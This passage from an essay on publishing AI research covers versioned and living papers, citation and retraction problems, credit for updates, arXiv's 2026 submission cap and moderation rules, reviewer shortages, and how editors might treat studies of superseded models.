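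Retractions are consistent with this, though they are a crude measure. Retraction Watch, a group that tracks them, has listed several hundred COVID-19 papers out of several hundred thousand published, or very roughly one in a thousand. The true rate of serious error is certainly higher, because retractions can take years and many wrong papers are never retracted. The pandemic evidence supports releasing dated results early, but not trusting them equally, since the worst errors came from data that neither editors nor preprint moderators had examined. AI researchers have an advantage here because they can often publish every prompt, answer and score with the first version.

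### Citations, corrections and credit

Updating a paper can make citations to it misleading. An arXiv address without a version number leads to the newest version. If an author cites version 1 for a score of 52% and a later version reports 90% for a newer model, a reader who follows the link may see the 90% and think the citation is wrong. Citing the version number and date prevents this. F1000Research and Cochrane give each version its own permanent identifier, which lets readers find the version cited but splits the citations between several records.

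Telling earlier readers about a reversed conclusion is much harder. arXiv includes replacements and withdrawal notices in its regular announcements, according to *Availability of submissions*, but these reach people who follow the listings, not everyone who read or cited the old version. Even a retraction can go unnoticed. After the Surgisphere scandal, *Science* examined 200 articles that cited the company's two retracted papers and found that more than half used them as evidence without mentioning the retraction. A quiet replacement would presumably reach even fewer people. Authors who reverse a conclusion should say so in the first line of the new abstract and, where the publisher allows it, add a notice to the old version. They can also write to the teams behind any guidelines that relied on that version.

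Universities count papers when they assign credit, so a researcher who spends a year testing five new models for an existing paper may have nothing new to list. Publishing five short papers instead brings more credit but gives readers a worse record. Oettl and colleagues say that research communities still have to work out how to credit contributions to living publications. The International AI Safety Report gives each update its own title and list of writers, so people can claim the updates they worked on and don't have to take responsibility for later text they never saw.

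Authors can also lose credit because of the journal they choose. When eLife stopped making accept-or-reject decisions on papers, Clarivate, which calculates journal impact factors, stopped giving it one. Many employers and funders use impact factors to judge researchers, so an experiment in publishing can hurt a junior scientist's career even if it helps readers.

Finally, the authors have to say when the paper is finished. The triggers for retiring a living review apply here too, but a paper about AI can also go out of date in parts. Bengio and colleagues state openly that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only emerging risks and drops subjects that were in the 2025 edition, such as bias, privacy and copyright, so readers know to go back to the older text for those. Iacono goes further and schedules the next review of the paper on evidence half-lives for 17 July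 2027, or sooner if new data or evidence prompts one. The suggested wording for other authors includes the option of saying that they plan no further update. That statement is easy to add and would have helped readers of the many living reviews whose authors stopped updating them without saying so.

### Dated results in preprints, lasting claims in journals

Iacono proposes dividing the work between preprints and journals. Authors would post dated results as a preprint, with code and data, and release updated versions. Journal reviewers would concentrate on the claims meant to last, and on design, interpretation and ethics.

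The team from the previous section, which plans to test three chatbots in turn on people with medical symptoms, could post a version after each round, so that the public learns within weeks how people did with the current model. After the last round, it would send a journal one article on the questions that still matter once these models are replaced, such as whether people make better decisions with a chatbot that scores better on its own. Three reviewers would spend 18 hours on that article, instead of 54 on three separate papers.

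Reviewers still have to check the dated results, because a lasting claim rests on them. People may also act on the preprint before any reviewer has seen it. After the journal publishes, readers could assume that its approval also covers later versions of the preprint, so the preprint would have to show which version the reviewers read, as F1000Research's table does.

Preprint servers are also under strain. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv's monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI tools. The limit hasn't yet reduced total submissions, which reached a record 42,152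 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The announcement left some people wondering whether revised versions count toward the monthly limit, and the blogger telescoper (2026) could find no answer in its FAQ. They don't count, because the monthly limit applies to new submissions. Replacements have a separate limit of one a week, which begins after version 5, so a team could post a new version every month for years and stay well below that limit.

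The policy therefore favours rolling publication. A team that wrote a new paper for each monthly round would use half of one person's allowance, and arXiv may ask authors to combine papers that look like revisions of one another. The same team could put all 12 rounds into one record and keep its allowance for other work. As telescoper points out, the limit applies to the submitter and not to co-authors, so large groups can get round it, but a researcher working alone cannot. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, adds that rejected submissions count towards the total and that nobody may have more than three active at once. Avasthi mainly objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have.

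CERN Courier (July 2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. A team that uses AI to draft its monthly update could be suspended over one invented citation, so someone has to check every reference each time.

Under the second rule, arXiv's computer science section has since late 2025 required review articles and position papers, but not ordinary research papers, to pass outside peer review, according to The Decoder. A living evaluation that reports its own tests can still go straight to arXiv, but a living review of other people's AI studies has to pass peer review before it can be posted in that section, which brings back the delay that the proposal is meant to avoid. SocArXiv, a social science server, went further and paused most new papers about AI models for 90 days, except those that a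 journal had already accepted.

The other half of the test is whether journals have enough reviewers, which Iacono says the audit didn't measure. Reviewers appear to be scarce. NeurIPS received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,000 in 2025, and ACL Rolling Review now requires qualified authors to review other people's papers. The division of labour would ease the shortage only if authors sent journals fewer papers, one for each series of results. If they kept submitting every round to a journal and posted updates too, reviewers would have more work. Universities encourage authors to do this by counting their papers.

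### What an editor can do about a superseded model

Suppose an editor receives a paper on a sound trial in which 720 people used either a chatbot or their usual sources. The developer has since released a newer model. The editor could reject the paper, demand a rerun with the new model, or publish it with a dated note.

Rejecting papers that test older models saves reviewers' time and pushes researchers to start with newer ones. But it most disadvantages the slowest studies, which include most of those with human participants. Researchers can submit the results of a multiple-choice test within weeks of a model's release, but a large trial takes longer. The rule could also have excluded most of the records in Iacono's audit and the Oxford trial of health advice.

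A rerun gives readers the most useful new information, if it is feasible. Asking a model 200 written questions again may take an afternoon. Repeating a trial with 720 people might take three months, and another round of review might take three more, by which time the paper could be out of date again. An open-ended request for a rerun also invites p-hacking, so an editor should ask for only one, name the model or the rule for choosing it, and agree to publish the result whatever it is.

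Adding a dated note takes the least work and keeps the evidence available, but few people read notes. If the title says that "AI chatbots" fail at something and the model's successor is mentioned only in a note on page nine, most readers will remember the title. The note works only if the authors also put the model and test date in the title or abstract and limit their conclusion to that model and date.

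Journals' published rules give editors some guidance, though mostly on related questions. TMLR tells reviewers to ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, and it doesn't require a result to be the best or newest. By that standard, an old model is no reason to reject a paper that describes it accurately, but a claim about "current AI" based on it would fail. ACL's policy treats papers that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline as contemporaneous, so authors needn't make detailed comparisons with them. An editor could apply the same three-month limit to models and never require a rerun on newer ones. The JAMA journals ask authors who use AI tools to give the name, version and dates of use. Those details make a dated note possible, but the rule doesn't cover when one is needed.

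The editor should choose which rule to apply based on the paper's claim. For the trial of 720 people, the editor should publish with a note, because the finding about how people use chatbots may still hold after the model changes and a repeat would cost too much. If the claim were instead that the best available model fails 200 written cases, the editor should ask for a single rerun, because it would be cheap and could overturn the conclusion. Rejection makes sense when the authors won't limit a claim about current AI to the model they tested, or when the paper only ranks products that people can no longer use.
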